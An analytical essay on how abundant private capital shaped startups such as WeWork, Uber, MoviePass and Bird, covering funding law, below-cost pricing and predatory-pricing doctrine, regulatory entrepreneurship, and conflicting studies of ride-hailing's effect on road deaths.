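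In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2018), Ewens and Farre-Mensa tested the effects of the 1996 law by comparing startups that needed large sums with younger ones that didn't. After the law, late-stage rounds became 4.5 percentage points more likely than early-stage ones to include an investor from another state, but only in states that had not already aligned their rules with those of other states. Late-stage rounds also became more likely to be very large, and US funds that invested in late-stage companies grew 43 percent more than early-stage funds. Funds abroad showed no such change. The results held with information technology excluded, so the internet boom is unlikely to explain them.

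The comparison covers only 1994 to 1998, so it shows that the law started a change but not how much of the later growth the law caused. Private startups at least four years old raised $1.3 billion in 1995 and $33 billion in 2015, according to NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020). Of the startups that first raised money in 1994, 26 percent went public, compared with 2 to 3 percent of those that first raised money in 2000 or later. The dot-com crash must account for part of that drop, and Ewens and Farre-Mensa don't claim that the law was the only cause.

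Many founders kept their companies private because they wanted to retain control. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that founders who first raised money in states and years where public pension funds were rich kept larger stakes. Their companies were then less likely to have gone public or been sold seven or ten years later. Plentiful pension money seems to have strengthened founders' position against their investors, who needed exits to repay limited partners.

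Most of the new late-stage money came from outside traditional venture funds. Private equity funds, mutual funds, hedge funds and similar investors supplied over three-quarters of it in 2015, according to NBER. Gornall and Strebulaev calculate that the mutual fund company Fidelity put more than $1.3 billion into unicorns that year, more than any US venture fund invested. Ewens and Farre-Mensa find that startups have raised more money since 2017 than companies have raised by selling new shares on US stock exchanges.

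In 2017 the Japanese technology group SoftBank launched the Vision Fund with nearly $100 billion, slightly more than all US startups raised that year. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund was the largest outside investor. A fund of that size can't do much with small companies, because even if it divided its money evenly among 100 startups, each would get almost $1 billion. A startup whose rival received such a sum had to raise a comparable amount or hope that the rival would waste the money.

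Tiger Global, a New York investment firm that began as a hedge fund, relied on speed. In 2021 it made more than 300 private investments, often deciding within days and rarely asking for a board seat. Founders got money with little interference, and other funds had less time to examine a company before someone else bought in. Many shares bought in 2021 could later be resold only at a discount, partly because of this haste.

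These changes depended only partly on interest rates. Congress passed the 1996 law when the policy rate was above 5 percent, and the Vision Fund began while the Federal Reserve was raising rates. Low rates probably increased the flow of capital, but the law had made it possible more than a decade earlier.

### WeWork

SoftBank supplied WeWork with enough money to stay off the stock market. Adam Neumann and Miguel McKelvey founded WeWork in New York in 2010. It took long leases on office buildings, fitted them out and rented space to freelancers and companies on flexible terms. To expand abroad, it raised $4.4 billion from SoftBank in 2017 at a valuation of $20 billion, and another $2 billion in January 2019 at $47 billion. These figures come from a court declaration by David Tolley, a later chief executive, summarised in Estates Gazette's *WeWork's CEO on what went wrong* (2023).

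SoftBank was already WeWork's largest backer when it invested $2 billion at a valuation of $47 billion, which bought about 4 percent of the company. That purchase also set the price of the shares SoftBank already held, and no other large investor had to agree that WeWork was worth that much. By the summer of 2019, SoftBank and the Vision Fund had invested or committed about $10.65 billion, according to CommercialSearch's *IPO Filing Reveals Costs of WeWork's Growth Spree*, out of more than $12 billion that WeWork had raised.

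WeWork published its accounts on 14 August 2019, ahead of a planned listing. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that its loss had grown from about $430 million in 2016 to $884 million in 2017 and $1.6 billion in 2018. *WeWork's IPO Filing Reveals Revenue Growth and Cash Burn* (Baker and Huet, 2019) reported that in the first half of 2019 revenue more than doubled to $1.54 billion and the loss was $690 million. All these losses exclude the share borne by outside partners in WeWork's subsidiaries. With that share included, the half-year loss was $905 million.

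WeWork defended the losses in the way that Hoffman and Yeh would recommend. It had 527,000 memberships, almost twice as many as a year before. Only 30 percent of its locations were mature, and it said it could become profitable if it stopped expanding and let the others fill up. Investors had to take that on trust, because WeWork opened new locations so quickly that its overall results were a poor guide to how the old ones would perform.

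WeWork's leases made the bet dangerous. Calcalist's *WeWork's Prospectus* put future lease payments at around $47 billion, against $2.4 billion in cash. Customers could leave much sooner than WeWork could get out of its leases. This put WeWork in much the same position as the manufacturers in Sterman and colleagues' simulation, which kept paying for capacity after demand had fallen short.

SoftBank also could not easily have restrained Neumann. Each held about 115 million shares, but most of Neumann's carried 20 votes each, according to Global Venturing's *We Company releases billion-dollar IPO filing*. SoftBank had roughly one-twentieth of the founder's voting power, though it had supplied most of the money.

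Public investors balked at the accounts, and WeWork abandoned the listing. Neumann resigned as chief executive and gave up majority control. The company then needed cash urgently, and SoftBank provided about $5 billion more. It had taken stock market investors six or seven weeks to reject a valuation that had stood for eight months in private. If WeWork had needed their money in 2017, it would have had to publish its losses and answer questions about its leases when it was much smaller.

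Stock market investors were less strict two years later. In October 2021, with the policy rate back near zero, WeWork did go public by merging with a listed company that existed only to buy another business, though at a much lower valuation. It lost $3 billion as a public company, according to Bloomberg's *WeWork's Bankruptcy Caps Swift Downfall for $47 Billion Standout* (2023). When it filed for bankruptcy on 6 November 2023, it had $15 billion of assets, $19 billion of liabilities and 777 sites in 39 countries.

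Overexpansion was only one cause of WeWork's bankruptcy. The pandemic emptied offices, and memberships fell from about 650,000 in early 2020 to 470,000 a year later. They recovered to 682,000 by the end of 2022, but WeWork was often giving discounts to keep customers. Mathews (2023), in *A former Blackstone exec wants to salvage WeWork from bankruptcy*, adds that rising interest rates led building owners to cut rents, which gave WeWork cheaper competitors while it was still paying for old leases. Its rival Knotel and subsidiaries of another rival, IWG, had also sought bankruptcy protection. But WeWork's attempt to list failed in 2019, before any of this happened, so the pandemic can't explain why it first needed rescuing.

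Bloomberg estimated SoftBank's losses on its WeWork shares at $11.5 billion, with another $2.2 billion of loans at risk. WeWork shed over $4 billion of debt in bankruptcy and kept operating throughout, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *WeWork emerges from chapter 11*, so its customers kept a service that investors had paid for.

### Is capital a strategy?

William Janeway, an economist and long-time venture investor, thinks that companies like WeWork were a predictable result of cheap money. Janeway (2022) argues that years of low rates made investors willing to buy shares they couldn't easily resell, and that founders came to treat the size of their funding as a competitive advantage. He replies in *Capital is not a strategy* (2022), as reprinted in the Oman Observer, that capital is "a resource whose supply and cost are highly variable historically". A plan that works only while investors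 are generous will fail when they stop being generous, however good the product is.

Janeway also argues that plentiful money harms judgment. Traditional venture investors examined business plans because they could refuse to fund them. Once mutual funds and sovereign funds were offering more money with fewer questions, a refusal meant little, and power moved from investors to founders. The newcomers were often unwilling or unable to govern the companies they bought into. Janeway's test is whether a company can show how, before its current money runs out, it will start taking in more cash from customers than it spends. Seven years earlier, in the interview *Good Bubbles, Bad Bubbles*, Janeway (2015) advised startups to protect themselves with cash flow and control.

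This test would have excluded some successful companies if applied strictly. In 2008, SpaceX had failed rockets and a valuation that Gornall and Strebulaev estimate was four times its fair value, yet it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. O'Reilly agrees with Janeway that capital is not a strategy, but makes an exception for SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Both companies spent their money on research, factories, rockets and cars, which they had to pay for before they could sell anything. The government also helped both, through NASA's payments to SpaceX and subsidies for electric cars.

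By contrast, O'Reilly points out that Google needed only $36 million of venture money to become dominant. Facebook raised billions but spent them on data centres, and insiders say its business was close to profitable all along. These examples suggest that large rounds help most when a company must build something expensive, and that an internet company with a good product may need little venture money. But the examples are all famous successes, picked in hindsight. A fair comparison would include companies that built something expensive and failed. Better Place, which is in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample, built charging and battery-swapping stations for electric cars and went bankrupt in 2013.

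Staying private for longer can also be useful in itself. A company with patient investors can accept years of losses on a difficult project without explaining each quarter's results to public shareholders. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that startups could now grow to a size that once required a listing, and they don't regard the decline in listings as a market failure. This defence holds only if investors will stop a bad project, and SoftBank did not do so at WeWork until the money had nearly run out.

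David George, who runs a16z's fund for larger companies, makes a bolder defence in the podcast that Dong reported. He says that investing in an AI company can now compound its lead, because money buys computing power, which improves the product. He says this is the first time in his career that this has been true. Before, he says, too much money could ruin a startup, because the company would hire a thousand people who got in one another's way. George has an interest in the claim about AI, as his firm invests in such companies. But his account of the earlier period goes against that interest, and it largely agrees with Janeway's.

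## Selling below cost to gain users

A startup with more money than it needs for staff and offices can use some of it to subsidize low prices for customers. Whether the subsidy is a gift, an investment or an attack on rivals depends largely on what happens to the price later.

### What a customer costs and earns

The contribution per sale is the price minus the costs the sale causes, such as a driver's pay. Customer acquisition cost is what a company spends to win one customer, through means such as advertising and free trials. Lifetime value is the total contribution the company expects from that customer before they leave. Spending on growth pays off only if lifetime value exceeds acquisition cost by enough to cover fixed costs, such as engineers' salaries, and to reward investors for waiting.

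Suppose a ride company charges $10 for a trip that costs it $12, mostly in payments to the driver. It loses $2 a ride, so a customer who takes 50 rides costs it $100. Then its rivals merge or give up. The company raises the fare to $14, and its cost falls to $11.50 because it no longer has to outbid anyone for drivers. It now earns $2.50 a ride and needs 40 rides from each customer to recover the $100. If half the customers leave when the fare rises, it needs 80 rides from each one who stays.

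Investors also want a return for the time they wait. If five years pass between the losses and the recovery, each remaining customer must take roughly the following number of rides.

| Return investors want | All customers stay | Half leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 |
| 10 percent a year | 64 | 129 |
| 20 percent a year | 100 | 199 |

Cheaper capital therefore makes a subsidy easier to justify. But the result depends even more on whether the company can keep the fare at $14. A newcomer with the same $11.50 cost could charge $13 and still make money, unless something keeps it out of the market. Network effects might keep it out, although in ride-hailing they work city by city and many people have two apps.

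### Uber's losses and prices

Uber's first service offered chauffeured cars at about one and a half times the price of a taxi. In 2012 two rivals, Sidecar and Lyft, began letting people drive passengers in their own cars, and Uber copied them with a cheaper service called UberX. Uber then raised $258 million in 2013 and about $24 billion in all before it went public in 2019. It used the money to pay drivers bonuses, cut fares and give away trips. In 2014 it advertised UberX as costing half as much as a taxi.

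Uber's operating losses, which Wansley and Weinstein take from its listing documents, rose from $644 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2015, $3 billion in 2016 and $4.1 billion in 2017, then fell to $3 billion in 2018. They total about $12 billion. Some of that came from spending on things other than below-cost rides, including a self-driving car project that cost more than $2.5 billion before Uber abandoned it.

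The size of the subsidy is hard to determine from the accounts. Stratechery's *Uber Questions* explains that Uber subtracted discounts and driver incentives before reporting its main revenue figure, so much of the subsidy appeared as lower revenue instead of higher costs. In early 2019 O'Reilly said that Uber and Lyft were spending 55 percent of net revenue on driver incentives, passenger discounts, sales and marketing.

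Abroad, Uber faced rivals that could also afford to lose money. It sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016 and its South-East Asian business to Grab in 2018, taking a stake in each buyer. In the United States, Lyft survived, and Uber's share of the ride-hailing market fell from over 90 percent in early 2015 to about 75 percent in 2023.

Uber and Lyft fares in the United States began to rise noticeably in 2018. By July 2021 they had gone up 92 percent, according to figures that Wansley and Weinstein cite, while consumer prices had risen about 10 percent. Drivers were scarce in 2021 after the pandemic, so the end of subsidies can't explain the whole increase.

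Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, two of whom worked for Uber, studied fare increases in an earlier period. They found that after an increase, drivers worked longer hours but spent less of that time carrying passengers, and within about two months their hourly earnings were roughly back to their previous level. Passengers waited less but were probably worse off overall.

Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, $1.1 billion, after a loss of $1.8 billion the year before, according to City AM's *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit*. That was about 12 cents for each of its 9.4 billion trips, including food deliveries. Net profit was $1.9 billion, partly because of a $1 billion gain in the value of Uber's investments, PhocusWire reported. A week later, Uber announced that it would buy back up to $7 billion of its shares, according to Lung (2024) in *Uber’s first profitable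 year brings another milestone*.

Uber would need 11 years of operating profit at the 2023 rate to match its losses from 2014 to 2018. At the rate of the last quarter of 2023, when it reported an operating profit of $652 million, it would need less than five years. Neither estimate includes the losses after 2018 or any return for investors.

### MoviePass

Uber could argue that each new driver shortened the wait for riders, but growth brought no similar benefit to MoviePass, an American cinema subscription company. In August 2017 MoviePass cut its price to $9.95 a month for up to one film a day. It generally paid cinemas the full price of each ticket, around $9 on average, so it lost money on anyone who went more than once a month, and the offer appealed most to people who went often.

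MoviePass had more than 3 million subscribers within a year, but each new subscriber added to its losses without making the service more useful to the others. The company hoped cinemas would eventually give it discounts for bringing them customers. They had little reason to, and AMC, the largest chain, started its own subscription instead. Customers saw many films cheaply while the low price lasted, but MoviePass ran short of cash in July 2018 and closed the following year.

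### Selling the shares before the losses are recovered

In classic predatory pricing, a rich company sells below cost until its rivals leave, then charges a monopoly price to recover its losses. In the startup version, which Wansley and Weinstein call "venture predation", early investors wait until the company dominates its market, then sell their shares to buyers who expect monopoly profits.

Suppose the invented ride company has lost $100 million gaining a million customers. If later buyers expect each customer to take another 200 rides at $14, they might value those customers at up to $500 million, ignoring the delay before the money comes in. Early investors who sell at that price make a profit. A new rival may then force the fare down to $11.50, at which the buyers make no profit on the rides.

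Staying private helps a company that sells below cost, because rivals and their lenders cannot see its accounts and may mistake a subsidy for a real cost advantage. A startup known for endless funding can also scare investors away from its competitors. The founder of NextSpace, an office-sharing company, said that WeWork opened sites within a few blocks of each NextSpace location and charged slightly less. When he sought money to compete, venture investors asked why they shouldn't invest in WeWork instead. Benchmark, an early investor in both WeWork and Uber, sold $315.5 million of WeWork shares before the company's failed listing, about 15 times what it had invested.

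Startups often have innocent reasons to sell below cost, such as attracting the first riders and drivers to a new service. Wansley and Weinstein consider pricing predatory when it is aimed at particular rivals and goes on for years. They accuse Uber of both. It tracked which of its drivers also worked for Lyft and offered them bonuses, and it kept subsidising rides long after it had enough riders and drivers. Weinstein told Fortune that Uber "prevailed through burning cash, not through being better."

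Uber's app was easy to copy, but passengers also care how soon a car arrives, so a subsidy that brings in more drivers improves the service itself. That improvement may or may not have been worth the money spent on it.

Having money to lose does not guarantee dominance either. The scooter rental company Bird spread to 120 cities in its first 14 months, charging as little as 10 cents a minute after a $1 fee. But Lime and other startups had venture money too, and anyone could buy similar scooters from the same Chinese suppliers. By late 2019 Bird was charging 39 cents a minute. Investors had paid for a short period of cheap rides, while Bird's founder had already sold $44 million of shares.

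### The legal test

Predatory pricing is illegal in the United States, but plaintiffs rarely win. The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had introduced generic cigarettes at about 30 percent below the price of the big brands, and its larger rival Brown & Williamson undercut them. Liggett argued that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices, which would keep smokers on expensive brands. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed with the judge, 6–3.

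Under this test, a plaintiff has to prove two things:

1. The defendant's prices were below an appropriate measure of its own costs.
2. The defendant had a reasonable prospect of later recovering its losses by charging more than a competitive price. Under the main US monopoly law, the Sherman Act, the standard is a "dangerous probability".

Liggett failed on the second requirement. The justices accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months and intended to harm competition. But Brown & Williamson had only 11 or 12 percent of the cigarette market, so most of the benefit of higher prices would have gone to its competitors. For it to recover each $1 it lost, the industry would have had to earn about $9 of extra profit. For a company with Uber's three-quarters share of the American ride-hailing market, the figure would be only about $1.33.

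The court reasoned that if a company never recovers its losses, customers simply get low prices. It also worried that punishing too many price cuts by mistake would keep prices high, since companies normally compete by cutting prices.

In the ride example, a $10 fare against a $12 variable cost would probably satisfy the first part of the test. The plaintiff would then have to show that the company could keep charging about $14 for long enough to earn back the $100 per customer plus a return on it. But a rival that goes bankrupt during the subsidy may have to sue years before the fare goes up. It must also persuade the court that a company in a new, fast-changing market will stay dominant, and that its low prices were more than an introductory offer.

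A federal court in California reached different results in two cases against Uber. In 2020 a judge found Sidecar's claim plausible enough to proceed, because network effects might stop Lyft from expanding to hold down Uber's prices in cities where Lyft was much smaller. In 2021 Flywheel, another ride-hailing company, lost a similar argument because it had not explained why Lyft couldn't hold down Uber's prices.

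Wansley and Weinstein would prefer to abolish the second requirement. As a more realistic reform, they suggest letting plaintiffs meet it by showing that investors believed the company would recover its losses. But investors in almost every unprofitable startup believe something like this, so the reform would depend heavily on other evidence, such as how long the low prices lasted and whether the company aimed them at a rival.

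### Whether predation makes sense

The court's view that predatory pricing is rare came from economists associated with the University of Chicago. In 1958 John McGee argued that a predator loses more than its victims because it sells more. The victims can close for a while and return when prices rise, and new companies can join them. He argued that buying a rival would usually be cheaper than ruining it. In 1971 Roland Koller examined 26 cases that plaintiffs had won and found only seven real attempts at predation, four of which had succeeded. Koller conceded that predation might be rare partly because it was illegal.

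Parts of Uber's history support McGee's argument. O'Reilly points out that the American price war cost Uber far more than Lyft in places where Uber had the larger market share. In China and South-East Asia, the price wars ended in buyouts, though Uber was the seller.

Later economists showed that predatory pricing can be rational when rivals and lenders don't know the predator's true costs. In venture predation, investors can also sell their shares early, but the strategy works only if someone will pay a high price for them.

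Wansley and Weinstein reply that a small chance of monopoly profits can be worth a high price, and that Uber's failure to defeat Lyft was not inevitable, since Uber lost much of its market share after scandals in 2017 and 2018. But this reply weakens their case for changing the law. If buyers had good reason to expect monopoly profits, a plaintiff should in principle be able to show the reasonable prospect that the present test requires. If they did not, much of the harm fell on the buyers, while riders got cheap trips, though riders could still have lost if a better company had closed in the meantime.

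Buyers of Uber's shares were at least somewhat sceptical. Banks suggested a valuation of $120 billion in 2018. After investors saw the accounts, Uber listed at $82.4 billion and ended its first day at $69.7 billion, below its last private valuation of $76 billion. Early investors still made fortunes at that price. Wansley and Weinstein also acknowledge that low interest rates, a booming stock market and abundant venture capital may explain why the strategy became popular in the late 2010s. That fits the claim that cheap money encouraged companies to sell at a loss, but three companies are too few to test it.

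### What riders gained

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that people would have paid for something and what they actually paid. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, estimated it for UberX from almost 50 million observations in four American cities. They relied on the way Uber rounded its fare increases at busy times, which Marginal Revolution's *What is the social value of Uber?* (2016) explains. If Uber's software calculated that the normal fare should be multiplied by 1.249, Uber charged 1.2 times the fare, but at 1.251 it charged 1.3 times. Conditions were almost identical in the two cases, but riders in the second saw a price 8 percent higher. Cohen and colleagues could measure how much price affected demand by comparing how many people in each group booked a ride.

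One study found that riders gained about $1.60 of surplus for each dollar they spent, or roughly $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. Two of its authors were economists at Uber, according to UChicago News. *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy* (Lam and Liu, 2017) found a gain of only 72 cents per dollar spent on Uber and Lyft in New York, using a model that allowed people to switch to taxis or public transport. The gains were largest at times and in places that had been poorly served before.

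Even at the lower estimate of 72 cents per dollar spent, American riders would have gained about $3.1 billion from UberX in 2015, since the figures of Cohen and colleagues imply that they spent about $4.25 billion on it that year. New York may not be typical of the country. But Uber's worldwide operating loss that year was $1.3 billion, so investors' money probably accounts for only part of riders' gains.

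The higher estimate also suggests that many people would have ridden without a discount. If riders gained $1.60 on each dollar they spent, most of them would have paid a good deal more. Assuming a straight-line demand curve, raising the fare from $10 to $12, enough to end the loss in the ride example, would have cut rides by only about 6 percent. This calculation is rough because it relies on people's immediate reactions. Over several months they might have bought a car or gone back to the bus, and some people may have tried the app only because the first trips were so cheap.

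### Whether the money displaced competition

O'Reilly argues that venture investors chose the winners in ride-hailing before customers could. Sidecar launched the first service in which people drove their own cars, about three months before Lyft. By the time it closed in 2015, it had raised $35.5 million, compared with $2 billion for Lyft and $7.3 billion for Uber. In a healthier market, O'Reilly argues, many startups would have been able to try different fares, pay structures and business models over a much longer period. Instead, Uber and Lyft used subsidies to drive out their rivals and became profitable only through large price increases, and riders now often pay more than they did for the old taxis.

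Uber and Lyft kept rivals from competing on equal terms. A rival with a slightly better service and $35 million could not match their fares for long. The sums raised do not prove that money decided the contest, however, since investors may have given Uber more because it was already growing faster.

Inventing ride-hailing took little of this money. Sidecar's founder, Sunil Paul, had filed a patent on similar ideas in 2000 but decided that too few phones had GPS. Once smartphones were common, three companies launched nearly the same service within months of one another, before any of them had raised billions. Ride-hailing would almost certainly have reached the public without the later funding rounds.

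Without subsidies, ride-hailing would probably have spread more slowly, at least at first. Many cities fixed taxi fares and limited the number of taxis, so taxi companies could build an app but couldn't put more cars on the road on a Friday night. In San Francisco in 2017, ride-hailing provided 15 percent of vehicle trips within the city and taxis 1 percent. Much of this was new use, unless taxis had once provided about a sixth of those trips. O'Reilly concedes that without blitzscaling, red tape might have stopped the new services altogether. A slower start might also have given taxi companies time to catch up and drivers more companies to work for. O'Reilly says we'll never know, and nobody seems to have compared cities that received large subsidies with similar ones that did not.

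### Use after the subsidies

People kept using Uber when it stopped losing money. In the second quarter of 2019, Uber had 1.68 billion trips and 99 million monthly users worldwide. In 2023 it averaged 2.35 billion trips a quarter, 40 percent more, even though the average amount customers paid per trip had risen from about $9.40 to $14.70, far more than inflation.

These totals may make ride-hailing look stronger than it was, because they combine rides with food deliveries, and the value of bookings also includes freight. Deliveries were growing much faster than rides even before the pandemic. Uber reported that in the last quarter of 2019 the value of food orders was 73 percent higher than a year earlier, and the value of rides 20 percent higher. Part of the higher average price is therefore the price of meals. The totals also leave out customers in China and South-East Asia who kept using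 Didi and Grab after Uber left.

Total use of Uber continued after the heaviest subsidies ended, but we can't tell from these figures how many riders stayed, how many were new, or how many needed the subsidy to start. Someone who still books a ride at $14 might well have tried the service at $12.

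## Launching before the rules are settled

Ride-hailing spread quickly partly because fares were low and partly because Uber and Lyft opened in cities where the law seemed to forbid their service. Airbnb and the scooter companies often did the same. By the time officials had decided what to do, many people were using the services and didn't want to lose them.

### How fast the services spread

Uber opened in San Francisco in May 2010. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) reports that ride-hailing companies operated in 80 percent of US cities with at least 100,000 people by the end of 2014. The Pew Research Center found that 15 percent of American adults had used ride-hailing in 2015 and 36 percent in 2018. Airbnb counted 47,000 guests in the summer of 2010 and nearly 17 million in the summer of 2015. Shared electric scooters spread even faster. Bird put its first scooters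 on the streets of Santa Monica, California, in September 2017, and Americans took 38.5 million trips on shared scooters in 2018 and 86 million in 2019.

Smartphones and app stores would have produced some of this speed even without unusual funding. The share of American adults with a smartphone rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 56 percent in 2013 and 68 percent in 2015, and a new company could reach all of them through an app store at little cost. The messaging service WhatsApp had 450 million monthly users in February 2014 after raising only about $60 million, though it didn't have to recruit drivers or buy scooters.

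Airbnb booked its millionth night in February 2011, when it had raised about $7 million. Its hosts already had homes to rent, and it operated through its website for two years before releasing a phone app. Investors' money probably sped up its expansion abroad, but home-sharing was already growing quickly without much of it.

Ride-hailing is harder to judge. It spread faster across American cities after 2013. That year, the share of adults who owned a smartphone passed half, Uber raised $258 million, and California became the first state to write rules for the new services. Any of these could have caused the faster spread. Smartphones made the service possible, and money probably determined how many cities a company could enter at once.

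Most adults had owned phones for years before the scooter boom, so phones can't account for its timing. Scooter companies had to buy every vehicle they rented out, so their growth depended directly on funding. Bird raised more than $400 million in its first ten months.

### Changing the law by growing

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the law professors Pollman and Barry (2017) gave that name to building a business that makes changing the law a significant part of its plan. Most corporate lobbying instead protects a business that is already legal, as when American carmakers fought fuel-efficiency rules. Barry and Pollman's 2016 draft of the article describes how the newer companies try to change the law.

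The company starts by entering a market where the law is unclear or hostile. It can argue that lawmakers did not have its product in mind, since it did not exist when they wrote the rules. The company cares less about whether this argument is correct than about how long it can keep operating. Uber reportedly ignored an early order from transport regulators in San Francisco to stop. In Paris, it paid drivers' fines after a new law made one of its services illegal.

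Next, the company grows before regulators can respond. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued that hotels would need time to notice Airbnb, and that officials would need more time to debate, pass and enforce new rules. By then, he argued, Airbnb would be a viable business around the world and most people would be on its side. Wong also thought that managers who broke minor laws bore little personal risk beyond the failure of the company. For a venture fund, a possible ban is one of many ways a risky company can fail.

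Subsidies can therefore also help a company avoid a ban by winning it supporters. Uber once cut fares by 25 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid drivers the difference. Suppose a city is worth $100 million to a company that is allowed to stay, and the chance of a ban is 50 percent. If $20 million of cheap rides would win enough supporters to cut that chance to 20 percent, the discounts would be worth $30 million to the company, even if they gave it no advantage over its rivals.

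Finally, the company asks its users to put pressure on officials. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop in 2014, Uber sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible. Hundreds of them wrote within a few days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In Illinois, a petition against a restrictive bill drew 25,000 signatures in its first hour, and the governor vetoed the bill.

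In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing. Uber added a feature to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan and directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the proposal. By the time the city froze the number of licences in August 2018, it had more than 100,000 hired cars, up from about 63,000 in 2015, and the freeze let Uber keep what it had gained.

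Airbnb used the same method in San Francisco, which had legalised many short-term rentals in 2014. In 2015 the company spent $8.4 million to defeat a ballot measure that would have restricted them further. According to Barry and Pollman, more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. The victory was again partial, because hosts still had to register with the city. When Airbnb began removing unregistered homes in January 2018, its San Francisco listings fell by about half. New York began enforcing a stricter registration law in September 2023, and short-term listings there fell by more than 80 percent within weeks, although many hosts switched to stays of 30 days or longer.

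Cities could act against scooters more easily, because officials could see them on the pavement and take them away. Bird, Lime and Spin began operating in San Francisco in March 2018 without permission. The city quickly passed a permit law and ordered all scooters off the streets by 4 June. Twelve companies applied for permits. In August the city chose two that had not launched early, Scoot and Skip, and allowed each 625 scooters to begin with.

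The setback for the companies that launched first was temporary. Bird bought Scoot in June 2019. That autumn the city issued new permits to Scoot, Lime, Spin and a subsidiary of Uber, and turned down Skip, one of the two companies that had waited. All three companies that had broken the rules were back within 18 months, Bird through Scoot.

These examples come mostly from companies that became famous, so they probably overstate how often the strategy works. Aereo, which sent broadcast television to subscribers over the internet, went bankrupt after the US Supreme Court ruled against it in 2014. A group in Ohio spent more than $20 million on a ballot measure to legalise marijuana and give the group's own backers the exclusive right to grow it commercially, but voters rejected the measure.

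### When the old rules deserve to go

Breaking a rule does less harm if the rule mainly protects established companies from competition. Limits on taxi numbers protected licence owners in this way and made their licences valuable. Many states also required carmakers to sell through independent dealers. Large carmakers had tried for decades to loosen those laws, but Tesla, which planned from the start to sell directly to customers, won exceptions in several states.

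Such rules can survive even if they harm the public more than they help the industry. A taxi owner could lose a fortune if the limit were lifted, while each passenger loses only a little by keeping it and has no reason to attend a council meeting. Barry and Pollman point out that an app can change this by making it easy for thousands of passengers to complain at once. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), a law review article, argues that such companies' lawbreaking also offers an overlooked opportunity for democratic feedback. Once a service is running, officials can learn what people want from it instead of guessing.

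But a company asks for rules that suit it, and these may not suit the public. It also hears mainly from its users, and someone who lives next door to a holiday flat or is hit by a scooter may not be one. Economists overlooked such people too. In 2014 the University of Chicago asked a panel of 43 leading economists whether letting Uber and Lyft compete with taxis, under the same genuine safety rules but without limits on prices or routes, would make consumers better off. All agreed. Barrios and colleagues note that none of the economists' comments raised possible harm to third parties.

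### Ride-hailing and road deaths

Ride-hailing could make roads safer by giving drunk people another way home, or more dangerous by putting more cars on the road. In New York data cited by Barrios and colleagues, drivers covered an average of 2.8 miles while waiting for a passenger, 0.7 miles on the way to the pick-up and 5.1 miles with the passenger aboard. Someone who leaves their own car at home for such a trip therefore replaces 5.1 miles of driving with 8.6. In a survey of seven metropolitan areas, only 39 percent of respondents would otherwise have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi. The rest would have walked, cycled, taken a train or stayed at home.

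Two careful studies used the same federal records of fatal crashes but reached opposite conclusions about the total effect. *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) used monthly data on Uber trips in each census tract, an area with about 4,000 residents. Barrios and colleagues used the dates when Uber and Lyft launched in each city.

| | Barrios and colleagues | Anderson and Davis |
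|---|---|---|
| Places | 2,970 towns and cities | About 45,000 census tracts |
| Main period | 2001–2016 | 2012–2016 |
| Measure of ride-hailing | Launch date of the first service | Uber trips in and around the tract |
| Places that never had the service | Included for comparison | Left out |
| All road deaths | About 3% more | 4.0% fewer |
| Alcohol-related deaths | No fall, perhaps a small rise | 6.1% fewer |

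Barrios and colleagues compared changes in cities where ride-hailing had arrived with changes in cities where it had not, allowing for each city's own long-term trend. Deaths rose among both pedestrians and people in cars. Miles driven, traffic delays and new car registrations also rose, as one would expect if ride-hailing added traffic.

Anderson and Davis compared changes in traffic deaths between tracts where Uber use grew a lot and tracts where it grew less. Alcohol-related deaths fell as trips increased, but they found no such effect between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., when drunk driving is rarer. A general improvement in roads or cars should have saved lives during the day as well. They estimated that Uber prevented 214 alcohol-related deaths and 494 road deaths of all kinds in 2019. A later version, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), raised the estimated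 reduction in all road deaths to 5.4 percent in the areas where Uber operates.

One reason for the disagreement is that a launch date is a crude measure, which treats a city with a few chauffeured cars the same as one with thousands of drivers. Anderson and Davis found that whether Uber had launched explained less than 3 percent of the variation in its use between tracts and over time. When they repeated their analysis with launch dates, some of their eight estimates were positive and some negative, and none was statistically significant. However, the 3 percent figure somewhat understates how well launch dates measure use in a study of whole cities, because it includes differences between neighbourhoods in the same city. Barrios and colleagues still found more deaths when they replaced launch dates with the number of Google searches for Uber and Lyft.

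Estimates of Uber's effect on deaths also depend on how researchers treat earlier trends. Suppose deaths in a city had been falling faster than elsewhere because of a road-building programme, which happened to end when Uber arrived. Researchers who assumed the old trend would continue would wrongly blame Uber for the end of the improvement. But if the programme continued, researchers who ignored the trend would credit Uber with lives that better roads had saved. Barrios and colleagues report that their estimate for alcohol-related deaths changed from a rise to a fall when they left out the separate trends for each city.

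Anderson and Davis's result seems somewhat more likely to be right, because they measure ride-hailing better and their daytime test is reassuring. It still depends on the assumption that nothing else was making nights safer in the neighbourhoods where Uber grew fastest. Earlier studies had found increases, decreases and no effect.

Better data might settle the question, but the companies control most of it. Uber and Lyft gave Barrios and colleagues launch dates but declined to share figures on drivers and usage. Uber gave Anderson and Davis trip counts on a scale that hid the true numbers, and its staff had the final say on what to release. New York and Seattle publish detailed trip records, so other cities could have asked for the same before they legalised the service.

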